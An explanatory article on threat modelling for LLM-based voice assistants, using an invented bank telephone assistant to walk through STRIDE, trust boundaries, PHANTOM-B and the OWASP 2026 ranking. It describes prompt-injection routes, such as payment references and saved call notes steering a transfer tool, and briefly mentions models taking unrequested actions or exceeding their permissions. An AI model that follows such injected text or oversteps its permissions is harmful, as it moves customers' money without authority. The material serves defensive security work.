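# Threat modelling for large language models and voice assistants: the method and the common threats

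## What threat modelling is and how language and voice assistants work

Threat modelling is a structured way to work out what could go wrong with a system and what to do about it, both before and during deployment. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners, defines it as analysing "representations of a system" to identify concerns about security and privacy. The representation is usually a drawing. Software companies developed the practice for ordinary programs. Engineers now also apply it to voice assistants and to applications built on large language models (LLMs), which generate text by predicting it piece by piece.

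The running example is a fictional bank that puts such an assistant on its telephone line. Callers can ask the assistant questions, have it block a lost card, and tell it to move money.

### Four questions

Adam Shostack, who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, reduced the method to four questions. The team first asks "What are we working on?" and usually answers with a sketch on a whiteboard. It then asks "What can go wrong?" and lists the threats. Next, it asks "What are we going to do about it?" and chooses a response to each threat. Finally, it asks "Did we do a good job?" and reviews the result.

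Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, defends this wording, which he settled between 2006 and 2014, almost word by word. "Working on" focuses the team on the part of the system that is changing now, where problems are still easy to fix, whereas "building" could lead the team to reopen finished work. "What can go wrong" avoids arguments about what counts as a threat. The question about responses allows a team to reduce, eliminate, accept or transfer a risk. Elimination is often the cheapest option. For example, a company that photographs identity documents at sign-up and never looks at the photographs again can stop taking them, and a bank can stop keeping call recordings that serve no particular purpose.

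The word "we" has proved to be a weakness. In *Who Are "We"?*, Shostack concedes that it means the people who make the system, and that their methods assume a trustworthy administrator. His example is a smart lock in a home with an abusive partner. The partner may have the administrator's password, or demand it, and the lock may notify him when the victim tries to shut him out. A bank can miss the same kind of threat, because a husband who knows his wife's date of birth and can pick up her phone doesn't look like a hacker. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the web's standards body, helps by having the team list everyone the system affects, whether or not they use it, and ask how it could harm each of them.

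### The basic terms

Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling* points out that anyone can threat model a house, because everyone knows that houses have doors, locks and windows. An asset is something worth protecting, such as a laptop on the kitchen table. A threat is a way an attacker or an accident could harm the asset, such as a burglar stealing the laptop or a pipe bursting above it. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets the threat happen, such as a window latch that no longer closes.

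The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from NIST, the United States standards institute, treats risk as a function of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. A broken latch is therefore a larger risk on a street with three burglaries this year than on a quiet street. A control is a measure that makes a threat less likely, less harmful or easier to detect, such as a new latch, a backup of the laptop's files or an alarm. Even with these controls, the burglar can still smash the glass. NIST's *residual risk* entry defines residual risk as the portion left after security measures, and somebody has to accept it.

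A threat model should cover accidents as well as attacks. NIST's guide gives the example of a server that goes offline. The owner loses the use of it whether the cause is a flood of hostile traffic, a malicious administrator, an honest administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut.

### Diagrams, trees and STRIDE

Unlike a general review of risks, threat modelling starts from the parts of one particular system. The modeller draws the system and examines its components. W3C contrasts this with listing the risks of a wedding, which requires no drawing.

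Threat modellers usually draw the system as a data flow diagram, which shows the outside parties, the processes that handle data, the stores that hold it and the flows between them. Course notes from the University of Minnesota describe outside parties, drawn as sharp-cornered rectangles, as things a designer must deal with but does not get to design. The diagram also marks trust boundaries, where data passes between parts that the team trusts to different degrees. According to Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, a request that crosses a trust boundary often needs proof of who sent it and that the sender is allowed to make it, and the receiving side may have to check or block the data that comes with it.

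An attack tree shows the ways an attacker could reach a goal. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of opening a safe. The goal is at the top, with the ways of reaching it underneath: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly in the first place. Any one of these is enough, so the goal is an OR node. Eavesdropping on the combination is an AND node, because the attacker must both listen in and get the owner to say it aloud. If each bottom entry is given a cost, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child and an AND node takes the sum of its children's costs. In Schneier's invented figures, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If that person were paid more, so that the bribe had to be $80,000, the cheapest such attack would be threats at $60,000, and the control would have added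 $40,000 to the attacker's cost rather than $60,000.

STRIDE, a checklist of six types of threat, shows beginners what to look for, which neither drawing does. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote it for Microsoft's product teams in April 1999. People at the company had modelled threats before, but *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) identifies their document as the first to set the practice down as a method. Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE* describes it as the first anywhere to structure how people find threats, although the document was not publicly available for more than a decade.

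| Type | Meaning | On the bank's telephone line |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone passes as another person or system | A stranger calls as the account holder |
| Tampering | Someone changes data without permission | An intruder alters a saved payee's account number |
| Repudiation | Someone acts and can later deny it | A customer disowns a transfer and the bank has no usable record |
| Information disclosure | Data reaches someone who should not have it | The assistant reads out another customer's balance |
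| Denial of service | The system becomes unavailable | Automated calls occupy every line |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains rights beyond their own | A caller with access to general information only gets a transfer made |

A team goes through the diagram element by element and asks which of the six STRIDE threat types could apply. The types overlap, and the early examples have aged well. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), for instance, gives as an example of spoofing an eavesdropper who captures a bank debit and sends it again. Microsoft warns that STRIDE can miss design flaws that people find only by thinking like an attacker.

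The phrase "threat model" has two meanings, which confuses engineers when they read research. In a company, it is the written record of a system, its threats and the chosen responses, while in a research paper it is often a statement of what the attacker can do. Shostack notes that "a network attacker" can be a complete threat model in the research sense, for which "attacker assumptions" is a clearer name. A paper may show that an attack on a speech system nearly always works, assuming that the attacker has a copy of the model and feeds it a clean audio file. The bank's attackers may have neither a copy of the model nor a clean phone line, so the bank has to compare these assumptions with its own callers before it relies on the paper's success rate.

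### Inside an LLM application

A language model takes a stretch of text, computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. It does not carry anything over from one conversation to the next. The rest of an assistant is conventional software, and much of that software's work is assembling the context window, which is all the text or audio the model receives for one answer.

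For the bank, the window begins with the system prompt, which contains the developers' standing instructions to discuss only banking, never read out a full card number, and ask for confirmation before a transfer. The earlier turns of the call follow, then the caller's latest words. If the caller asks about overdraft fees, a retrieval step searches the bank's documents and adds the relevant passages to the window, so the model can answer from this month's fee table rather than from its training text. Memory works similarly. The application saves notes from one call in a database and copies them into the window on the next.

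Tools let the model affect something outside the conversation. The developers describe functions in the window, for example one that blocks a card and one that transfers money. To transfer money, the model writes a short structured request that names the function, the account and the amount. The surrounding program reads the request, runs the function with the bank's credentials and puts the result back into the window. Because the model never touches the ledger directly, the bank can use this program to check a request before running the function.

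### From speech to answer and back

A voice assistant on a smart speaker uses a wake-word detector, a small program that monitors the microphone for one phrase and activates the rest of the system when it detects that phrase. An assistant reached by telephone doesn't need one because the call starts the session.

Suppose the caller says, "Send two hundred pounds to my sister." In a cascaded assistant, transcription software turns the sound into text, the text enters the context window, the model writes a tool request and a reply, and speech synthesis turns the reply into sound. Speaker verification runs separately on the audio. It scores how closely the voice matches the voiceprint from the customer's enrolment, and the bank sets the passing score. The language model receives at most the pass or fail result. The transcript usually leaves out how the words sounded, so a "yes" from the customer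 and a "yes" from a television in the room can produce identical transcripts.

A cascade is easy to build, but it passes its mistakes along. If transcription turns "fifteen" into "fifty", every later stage works with "fifty". *When Large Language Models Meet Speech* (2025), a survey, lists this and the delay from running several steps as the design's main drawbacks. The delay limits what a defender can add. In *ChipChat* (2025), a cascaded system built for speed, the total delay is roughly 170 milliseconds after transcription and about 880 at the synthesis stage. An extra check that takes half a second would be very noticeable on a call.

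An audio-language model takes in the sound without a separate transcription step. Software converts the audio into numerical units that enter the context window alongside any text, and some models produce speech the same way. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text x LLM x Text-to-Speech Combinations for AI Interview Systems* (2025) cites SpeechGPT as an early example and notes that such designs may reduce the errors that build up along a cascade. However, unless the bank makes a transcript separately, a filter that inspects text cannot check what was said.

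The two designs may not behave as differently as their diagrams suggest. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared two audio-language models with cascades built on the same underlying language models. Ultravox was almost indistinguishable from its cascade, while Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently, and the cascades did better in background noise. The audio models retained information about the manner of speaking but failed to use it. Two models are too few to support a general rule, but the result is a good reason not to assume that an assistant will notice a frightened or coached caller just because it receives the sound of the voice.

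### Where the older method comes under strain

Conventional software can keep its instructions separate from the data it handles. In a language model's context window, the system prompt, the fee table and the caller's words form one sequence of tokens, and nothing in the model reliably enforces which of them are instructions. Shostack (2026) describes this in *PHANTOM-B* as input "confused with code" and considers prompt injection, which exploits it, currently unsolvable. A trust boundary around the model therefore protects less than one around a database, because trusted and untrusted text mix inside it.

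The same request can also get a refusal one time and compliance the next, because applications usually have the model draw each token at random according to the probabilities it computes. One passed test is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond in later calls, and an investigator may be unable to reproduce the answer that caused a loss.

*Taking Maestro in Stride*, by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, uses a travel-booking assistant to examine how the ability to act affects threat modelling. If the assistant only exchanges data with an internal database, the threats are materially the same as for a conventional program, and STRIDE is enough. Once it can also reach outside vendors and the company's approval process, it becomes a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at the same time, and Bishop Fox concludes that this breaks STRIDE's assumption of fixed roles.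 Shostack takes the more conservative view that data flow diagrams need no extension for LLMs and that STRIDE still covers the whole system, with a supplementary list for the LLM parts. Both still use data flow diagrams and accept that threat modellers need to ask additional questions about the model.

For the bank, one of those questions is whose credentials the transfer tool uses. If the tool runs under a service account that can debit any customer's account, and nothing else checks the transfer, a caller who misleads the assistant can debit any account too, even if the system prompt forbids it.

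## Drawing the system and stating who might attack it

A team will only ask whose credentials the transfer tool uses if the tool is in its drawing. The first task of a threat model is therefore to describe the system, in five steps:

1. Fix the scope, meaning the parts the team will examine and the parts it will leave to someone else.
2. List the assets.
3. Draw the outside parties, processes, data stores and flows.
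4. Mark the trust boundaries.
5. Write down the assumptions.

Several design choices change the threats and are useful to know when fixing the scope. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 papers on attacks and defences, identifies these: where the prompts and data come from, what the model can reach, whether it shares infrastructure, which software libraries it depends on, and whether it keeps learning. If nobody on the team can answer one of these questions, the first task is to find out.

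Assumptions need as much care as the drawing. *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2025) models an assistant that answers questions from patients and doctors. It assumes that nobody fine-tunes the ready-made model (trains it further on new data), that contracts with suppliers cover the risk of poisoned training data, and that the model's answers are trustworthy. A bank with a good contract could adopt the first two assumptions, but not the third, because its assistant will sometimes quote the wrong fee. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), by the same researchers, drops the assumption about fine-tuning and includes an attack through the fine-tuning data in its attack tree. A bank that starts fine-tuning on its call transcripts would have to make the same revision, which is much easier if the old assumption is written down.

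### The bank's assistant

The bank and its numbers are invented for this example. The bank's assistant takes 10,000 calls a day. The bank rents the language model from a supplier and runs the rest of the system itself.

| Element | Drawn as | Who or what can put content into it |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Outside party | Anyone with a telephone |
| Telephone network | Outside party | The caller, the caller's surroundings, the phone companies |
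| Transcription | Process | Whatever sound the line carries |
| Assistant program, which assembles the context window and runs the tools | Process | The bank's developers |
| Model supplier | Outside party | The supplier's staff |
| Language model | Process | The supplier's updates, and everything in the window |
| Help articles | Data store | The bank's editors |
| Customer notes | Data store | Branch staff, and the assistant, which saves a summary of each call |
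| Account ledger | Data store | The bank's payment systems, and anyone who pays a customer and types a reference |
| Tools for balances, card blocks and transfers | Processes | The model's requests |
| Speech synthesis | Process | The model's replies |
| Recordings | Data store | The sound of every call |
| Logs | Data store | Full context windows, replies and tool requests |

The assets are the customers' money, balances, payment histories and voice recordings, the telephone service, and the bank's ability to show who ordered a transfer.

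When the caller asks to send two hundred pounds to her sister, her voice crosses the first trust boundary as it passes from the telephone network into the bank. The program adds the transcript and her customer notes to the context window and sends all of it across a second boundary to the supplier's machines. The model returns a tool request, and the program runs it against the ledger, which is a third boundary because a mistake there moves money. The reply then goes through speech synthesis and the telephone network to wherever the caller is.

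The symbol for the model affects which threats the team looks for. Nagaraja and Bahsi drew theirs as a process, to which all six STRIDE questions apply. They decided against a data store because a STRIDE checklist for stores leaves out spoofing and elevation of privilege. If they had called the model through a supplier's interface, they would have drawn it as an outside party and concentrated on spoofing and repudiation, for example an attacker who steals the access key or sets up a fake copy of the service. Drawing the bank's model that way would drop four of the six questions about the part that is easiest to mislead, although the team might recover some of them by examining the flows on either side. The table therefore lists the supplier as an outside party and the model as a process, even though the model runs on the supplier's machines.

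### Parts that beginners leave out

Beginners tend to draw this system as a caller, a model and a ledger, leaving out most of what fills the context window: the retrieved help articles, the customer notes that serve as memory, and the tool descriptions. Through the notes, something a caller says on Monday can reach the model on Thursday. If the bank buys a tool from another company, that company writes the tool's description, which becomes part of the model's input.

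Logs are easy to leave out of the diagram because they play no part in answering the caller. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) advises developers to log enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output. Full logs help catch attacks, but they also give the bank a second copy of every balance the assistant has looked up, and that copy needs its own protection. The model's supplier is also often left out, although it receives every context window and may update the model on a day the bank did not choose.

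For a voice assistant, the drawing has to include the caller's end of the line. The caller may be on speakerphone in a shared kitchen, where anyone can hear the account balance or say "yes" when the assistant asks for confirmation. The arrow labelled "caller's voice" therefore carries the sound of a room, and the bank cannot control who is in it. The telephone network can also distort or drop part of a sentence, and the caller's number it displays may be false.

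A diagram of the whole system doesn't show what is in the context window at a particular moment. The "threat snapshot" from *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) is a useful supplement. It isolates one state in an agent's run where a weakness in the model could appear. The paper uses these snapshots to build a security benchmark, but a team can also make a snapshot by hand. The bank's team could list everything in the window just before the model requests a transfer, and note beside each item who could have written it.

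### The least-trusted-input rule

Developers usually trust the components they made themselves. NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles* calls this reasonable for application code, whose behaviour developers can determine, but warns that anyone who supplies a substantial part of a model's input can manipulate or even control its output. Brauchler (2025), a technical director at the firm, concludes in his conference talk *When Guardrails Aren't Enough* that we can trust a model "exactly as much as the least trusted input it receives". David C passes on a version of this rule for permissions from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes material from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

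*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) states the rule formally. Each piece of data is labelled trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both kinds is untrusted. *APPA* (2026), a system for controlling what agents do with data, uses graded levels of trust and gives combined data the lowest level among its inputs.

Suppose the bank assigns level 3 to text from its own developers, level 2 to the words of a verified caller, and level 1 to anything a stranger could have written. A verified caller asks to send £200 to her sister. If the context window holds only the system prompt, the bank's tool descriptions and her words, the model's transfer request has a trust level of min(3, 3, 2) = 2, and the program can treat it as coming from the customer.

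However, the model doesn't know which account is her sister's, so it first uses the balance tool to look at recent payments. These include one penny from a stranger, with the reference "sister's new account" and a number. The level is now min(3, 3, 2, 1) = 1. The transfer request deserves no more trust than a request from the stranger, even if the model ignored the reference. To allow the transfer, the program needs grounds from outside the window, such as a match with a payee the customer saved earlier.

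The stranger's reference contains no instruction, so a filter that removes anything resembling a command would let it through. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this kind of attack judgment manipulation and distinguishes it from ordinary prompt injection. The agent has to read data to make its decisions, and false data can change them.

Passing the text through another model does not make it trustworthy either. In *SPA* (2026), another system that labels data, a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted. Similarly, if an impostor calls, the summary that the assistant saves in the customer notes should keep the impostor's trust level, even though the bank's own software wrote it.

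A related rule governs who may hear the output. Kolluri and colleagues give each item a set of permitted readers, and only people who appear in every set may read something derived from several items. Suppose a husband and wife bank separately, and each may read only their own notes, while staff may read both. Only staff may read a reply that draws on both spouses' notes, so the assistant should not say it to either spouse.

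This rule may be too strict, since most payment references are harmless and the model may have ignored the bad one. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which labels each response according to every message and tool description the model received, acknowledges that this may be overly conservative. It points to work by Siddiqui and colleagues, who find the messages that influenced a response and generate the response again from those alone. When software enforces a strict rule, it can also prevent tasks from being completed. Kolluri and colleagues report that earlier defences of this type lowered the completion rate by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks that includes banking. If the rule only guides a drawing, though, being too strict just adds a few lines to the team's list of threats, so there is little reason to relax it at this stage.

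Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user is trustworthy and that attacks arrive in the data. This is a bigger problem for the bank, because on a public telephone line the user may be the attacker, so level 2 in the example is only as reliable as the check that the caller passed.

### Boundaries in published threat models

Nagaraja and Bahsi's drawing of the healthcare assistant has five outside parties, seven processes, four data stores and 33 data flows. They divided the drawing into eight zones, most of which have a close equivalent at the bank.

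| Zone | In the healthcare assistant | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| User | Patients and doctors | Callers, the room and the line |
| Healthcare Platform | Patient records | Account ledger and customer notes |
| External Resources | Translator, knowledge base, analysis models | Any tool or service that another company runs |
| Orchestrator | Task planner, task executor, store of intermediate data | Assistant program |
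| LLM Interaction | The model | The model |
| External Communication | Repository that supplies new model versions | Model supplier |
| Model Management | Deployment process and stored model versions | Settings that select the model version |
| Data Logging and Metrics | Monitoring process and logs | Logs |

The three voice components have no obvious place in this scheme. The bank should give the recordings their own zone, since fewer people need access to them than to the logs.

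Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, treat every flow across a boundary as a possible route for an attack. In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment*, they also assume that flows inside a zone are secure because the parts trust each other. This saves a lot of work when there are 33 flows to examine, but the assumption is hard to reconcile with their attack tree. The planner, the executor and the store of intermediate data share the orchestrator zone, and the tree includes attacks that poison the store or insert a false task into the sequence. One resulting risk is that details from one patient's session leak into another's. Poor isolation of the assistant's memory can cause this without any attacker.

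I think the assumption is easier to defend for forged messages than for text. Nagaraja and Bahsi note that the attacker often needs internal access or a foothold in the network, so a team that guards the edges of the zone might stop an intruder who forges messages between programs. But a hostile sentence can enter the zone legitimately, as part of a document or a user's question, be saved in the store, and reach the planner later along an internal flow that nobody examined. At the bank, a caller can claim that "the branch has already approved this payee", and the assistant can save the claim in the notes and read it back on the next call. The bank should treat an internal flow as secure only if nothing in it originated outside the zone.

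Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, looked inside the software that surrounds the model, which they call the runtime. They audited the source code of OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers. Every stage of its runtime has the same privileges as the whole agent, so no internal boundary contains a fault in one of them. Three trust boundaries dominate their diagram: where the user's input enters the agent, where the agent hands work to its tools, and where it reaches out over the network. At each one they asked what attacker-controlled data crosses, what privileged operation follows, and which component handles the transition. This produced five checks, which carry over to the bank as follows:

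- **Before text enters the window:** is it safe to put this customer note beside trusted instructions?
- **Before a tool runs:** is the account number that the model wrote safe to pass on?
- **While the tool runs:** does the action stay within this caller's accounts?
- **Before anything leaves:** is this sentence safe to say aloud, or this line safe to log?
- **When a request arrives:** may this caller use this function at all?

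The permission check probably deserves the most attention. Zhang and colleagues collected 446 published OpenClaw vulnerabilities, and the largest class was bypassed authorization, with 77. These are reported flaws in one program for personal computers, so the proportions may be quite different in a bank. The audit also left out most denial of service, because it shows up only when a program runs, and repudiation, because it concerns the integrity of audit logs rather than the kind of weakness the audit was looking for. The bank's threat model needs to include both, because automated calls can fill its phone lines and customers will dispute transfers.

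### Who could cause the harm

The diagram helps classify attackers by what they can reach. Some can only speak to the system, which at the bank means any caller and anyone near a caller. This access is easy to get, and Nagaraja and Bahsi note that prompt injection against the healthcare assistant requires user access but no medical knowledge.

Other attackers can plant text that the model will read. They include the stranger with the penny and a customer who sends a letter of complaint that a clerk pastes into the notes. These attackers may never call the bank, so checking callers' identities won't stop them.

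A smaller group can alter a component. It includes the model supplier, the maintainers of the software libraries, and an intruder who has broken into the assistant program. Finally, some attackers work inside the firm. A developer could edit the program so that it skips the check on new payees, and a branch clerk could write a false customer note. Inside knowledge also makes some attacks from the other groups easier. In the healthcare study, an outsider who steals a session token does not know when it expires or what the session has stored, but a developer or administrator may. According to the same study, inside knowledge does not help someone who intercepts web traffic.

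Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A caller may know nothing at first and learn by ringing repeatedly and noting what works. A former employee may remember the system prompt and the list of tools. The best-informed attacker has a copy of the model and can compute how it responds to any input, which researchers call white-box access. Nagaraja and Bahsi point out that such an attacker may first have to break into the infrastructure to get the model's parameters. This obstacle protects the bank only while the supplier keeps the parameters private. If the bank switched to a model that anyone can download, every attacker could have white-box access to the base model without breaking in.

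Brauchler uses a matrix to connect attackers to consequences. The team lists the model's input sources and the destinations of its output, then looks for people who can write to a source and would gain from reaching a destination. In the bank's matrix, payment references lead to the transfer tool, and help articles lead to what the assistant tells every caller. Brauchler also suggests replacing each model in the diagram with an attacker and asking what that attacker could do. David C estimates the worst case in the same way, as whatever would happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools. If the transfer tool can debit any account, the attacker could take every customer's money.

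The exercise also covers harm that nobody intends. Bishop Fox includes valid users among the actors in its travel-booking example, because someone who mixes up the day and the month can get a correctly booked flight on the wrong date. A bank customer with two sisters can send money to the wrong one. If one call in 10,000 goes wrong like this, the bank will have about one such case a day.

The model can also take actions that nobody requested. *APPA* treats it as untrusted because hallucination or poor reasoning can make it propose any tool call, just as an injected instruction can. For example, a caller might ask what happens when a card is blocked, and the assistant might block her card. Models have also exceeded their permissions in real deployments, so the bank's list of possible causes should include the assistant, along with the callers, the strangers and the staff.

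## Choosing a list of threats to check against

Once the bank's team has finished the drawing and written down the possible attackers, it can turn to the question "What can go wrong?" People who have just built a system know how it should work, which makes it hard for them to imagine how it could fail. A list of known threats helps them look in places they would otherwise skip. But they may stop when they reach the end of the list, so they still need to check their own drawing for threats the list leaves out.

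The available lists serve different purposes. STRIDE and Shostack's PHANTOM-B are short sets of prompts that people can remember in a meeting and use to come up with their own examples. The OWASP Top 10 ranks risks, which helps a manager decide where to spend money first. MITRE ATLAS is a reference catalogue of attack techniques. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning mostly defines terms, and MAESTRO splits a system into layers and lists threats for each.

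In *Why PHANTOM-B?*, Shostack argues for prompts, saying that a team cannot learn from a general list of vulnerabilities how its own architecture will fail. He sells training in threat modelling, so he has a financial interest in this conclusion, but the bank example supports him. "Excessive agency" means little to the bank's team until somebody asks which accounts the transfer tool can debit.

### STRIDE on the language model

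Applied to the language model alone, and no longer to the whole telephone line, STRIDE produces threats like these:

| Type | Threat at the bank's language model |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | A caller says she works in the bank's fraud team, and the model follows her words as if staff had written them |
| Tampering | A stranger's payment reference changes the account number in the model's transfer request |
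| Repudiation | A customer disputes a transfer, and the bank cannot show whether her words or a stranger's text led the model to request it |
| Information disclosure | The model reads out a note that branch staff wrote for each other |
| Denial of service | A caller gets the model to use its tools over and over, which slows other calls and runs up the supplier's bill |
| Elevation of privilege | A caller who has passed no identity check talks the model into a transfer, and the program runs it with the bank's credentials |

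All six threats are worth recording. Prompt injection could cause at least four of them, so someone who has heard of it will write it down several times. But it isn't a STRIDE category, so someone who hasn't heard of it may never write it down.

Other problems have no natural place in the table. Suppose the model tells a caller that an overdraft costs £15 when the fee table lists £25. Nobody impersonated anyone or altered any data. A modeller could stretch "tampering" to cover the mistake, but the word is unlikely to make anyone think of it. STRIDE is equally unlikely to make anyone think of a clerk who stops checking the assistant's call summaries because they are usually right, or a model that gives worse answers to customers whose English is poor.

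STRIDE also has gaps with ordinary software. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier evaluation by Scandariato and colleagues, who found that the method took a fair amount of time and that analysts overlooked threats.

### PHANTOM-B's eight prompts

Shostack published PHANTOM-B in July 2026 to fill the gap around the model. The team keeps STRIDE for the whole system and asks eight additional questions wherever the drawing contains an LLM. For the bank, they might be:

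- Prompt injection: who can put text in front of the model, and what could they get it to do?
- Hallucination: what happens if the model invents a fee?
- Anthropomorphization: has a designer assumed that the model will keep to a rule because a conscientious employee would?
- Non-explainability: could the bank explain to a customer why the assistant refused to make her transfer?
- Training issues: what if the supplier's training data was poor, or somebody planted material in it?
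- Over-reliance: which of the model's outputs does the bank act on without a check?
- Missing security engineering: has the team done the ordinary work on the ledger, the passwords and the servers?
- Biases: do some customers get worse service?

The bank cannot answer the question about explanations just by asking the model why it refused. Shostack warns that the model will produce a plausible reason whether or not it is the real one.

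The eight categories overlap. Shostack accepts this because he wants them to prompt ideas and doesn't expect every threat to fit a single category. He left out controls, which he thinks change faster than threats, and threats that matter only to people who train models. Both omissions suit a bank that rents its model.

PHANTOM-B has no letter for leaked data. Shostack includes a question about which data the model can reach and where that data might end up, but someone working from the mnemonic alone could forget it. STRIDE includes leaks under information disclosure, which is a good reason to use the two lists together. Shostack says that a team can apply PHANTOM-B in under an hour and that he validated it with large cloud companies and banks. Because he is assessing his own method, an independent trial against other lists would be stronger evidence.

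### The OWASP ranking for 2026

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, issued a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August 2026. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account, gives the new order and the changes since 2025. OWASP also sorts the ten entries into three rings, which DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes as entry points, amplifiers that carry an attack further, and the final harms.

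| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | In short | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | Entry |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Private data reaches someone who has no right to it | Harm |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The model can do more than its job requires | Amplifier |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A model, data set or library from outside is faulty or malicious | Entry |
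| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts what the model learns from or looks up | Entry |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs or shuts others out | Harm |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | A believable wrong answer leads to a wrong decision | Harm |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Instructions or tool descriptions leak | Amplifier |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The search that selects text for the window has flaws | Amplifier |
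| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | Amplifier |

OWASP's numbering changes between editions. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), LLM06 meant excessive agency last year and now means unbounded consumption, so the bank should write the year beside any OWASP number in its records. A fall in rank doesn't mean that a risk has shrunk. Improper output handling dropped five places even though OWASP widened the category. Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, told ReversingLabs that it fell because everything above it had become more urgent.

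Earlier editions were based on a vote among practitioners. For 2026, the project checked the vote against records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. OWASP (2026) mentions only "thousands" of incidents in its announcement. The exact figures come from press and vendor accounts, which agree. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that the project gathered 7,714 records, of which 6,639 had enough detail for its classifiers to sort. The project left out the other 1,075, about 14 per cent.

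The vote counted for three quarters of the result and the incidents for one quarter. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the project leads chose this weighting because they did not want "one noisy year of data" to overturn the judgement of people who do the work.

The ranking also depends on how OWASP combined the vote with the incident data. Prompt injection came first in the vote, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the ranks, prompt injection's best possible score would have been 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. According to Invicti, the vote and the incidents fully agree on sensitive information disclosure. If that means it placed second on both, its average would have been 2, and it would have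 come first overall.

OWASP therefore probably combined scores, because scores preserve the size of a lead. A large enough lead in the vote can then outweigh a very low score in the incident record. For example, using invented scores out of ten, a risk with 10 in the vote and 1 in the incident record gets 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 1 = 7.75, while a risk with 7 and 8 gets 7.25.

### Why the vote and the incidents disagree

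OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect". It argues that teams work hard to stop these attacks, so few clean examples reach a public database and the count understates the risk. This could well be true, but a high count would also have supported ranking prompt injection first, so it is unclear from the ranking what evidence would count against the explanation.

A database of successful attacks cannot by itself show whether few attacks succeed because defences stop most attempts or because attackers make few. If it records ten successful prompt injections in a year, attackers may have made 1,000 attempts, of which defences stopped 990, or they may have made only ten and met no defences. To tell these cases apart, OWASP would need firms to share how many attempts they see as well as how many succeed.

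Another possible explanation is the way people record incidents. If a caller tricks the bank's assistant into reading out a stranger's balance, the public report may mention only the leaked balance, because victims can see the harm but may never find out how the attacker got in. A classifier that gives each incident one label would then file it under sensitive information disclosure rather than prompt injection. In OWASP's rings, prompt injection is at the edge, where attacks enter, and disclosure is at the centre, where the harm appears. Somebody could check this explanation by labelling the entry point and the harm separately in a sample of the 6,639 incidents.

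Another test would be to compare well-defended routes with neglected ones. Invicti describes instructions hidden in images, audio and video as mostly undefended. If strong defences explain the low count, a larger share of attempts should succeed through these routes than through well-defended ones. If few succeed despite many attempts, that would suggest the attacks are harder than the voters believe.

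The defence effect also seems to conflict a little with Wilson's statement to ReversingLabs that attackers improve their injections faster than models learn to detect them. Both can be true if firms limit what a model can do once an injection has fooled it. But Invicti goes too far when it concludes that low counts mean the defences are working, because low counts are equally consistent with victims not noticing the attacks.

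Whatever happens at other firms, the bank has enough reason to put prompt injection near the top of its own list, because its drawing already shows that a stranger's payment reference can influence the transfer tool.

Misinformation shows the opposite pattern, ranking near the bottom in the vote but near the top by number of incidents. This may be partly because anyone can recognise and report a chatbot's false answer, whereas finding a poisoned data set takes an expert. Mend.io, another vendor, concludes in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that the most expensive failures involve no attacker. The incident count can't establish that, because it measures frequency rather than cost. For the bank, though, frequency is reason enough to take false answers seriously, since 10,000 calls a day give the assistant many chances to quote the wrong fee.

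### When the model can act

Excessive agency rose to third because the vote and the incidents both pointed to systems that can act. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects to the ranking. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own security holes, so restricting it could leave it less secure. His argument may be fair for a system that maintains software, but it is much less persuasive for a telephone assistant, which doesn't need to debit the account of someone who isn't on the line.

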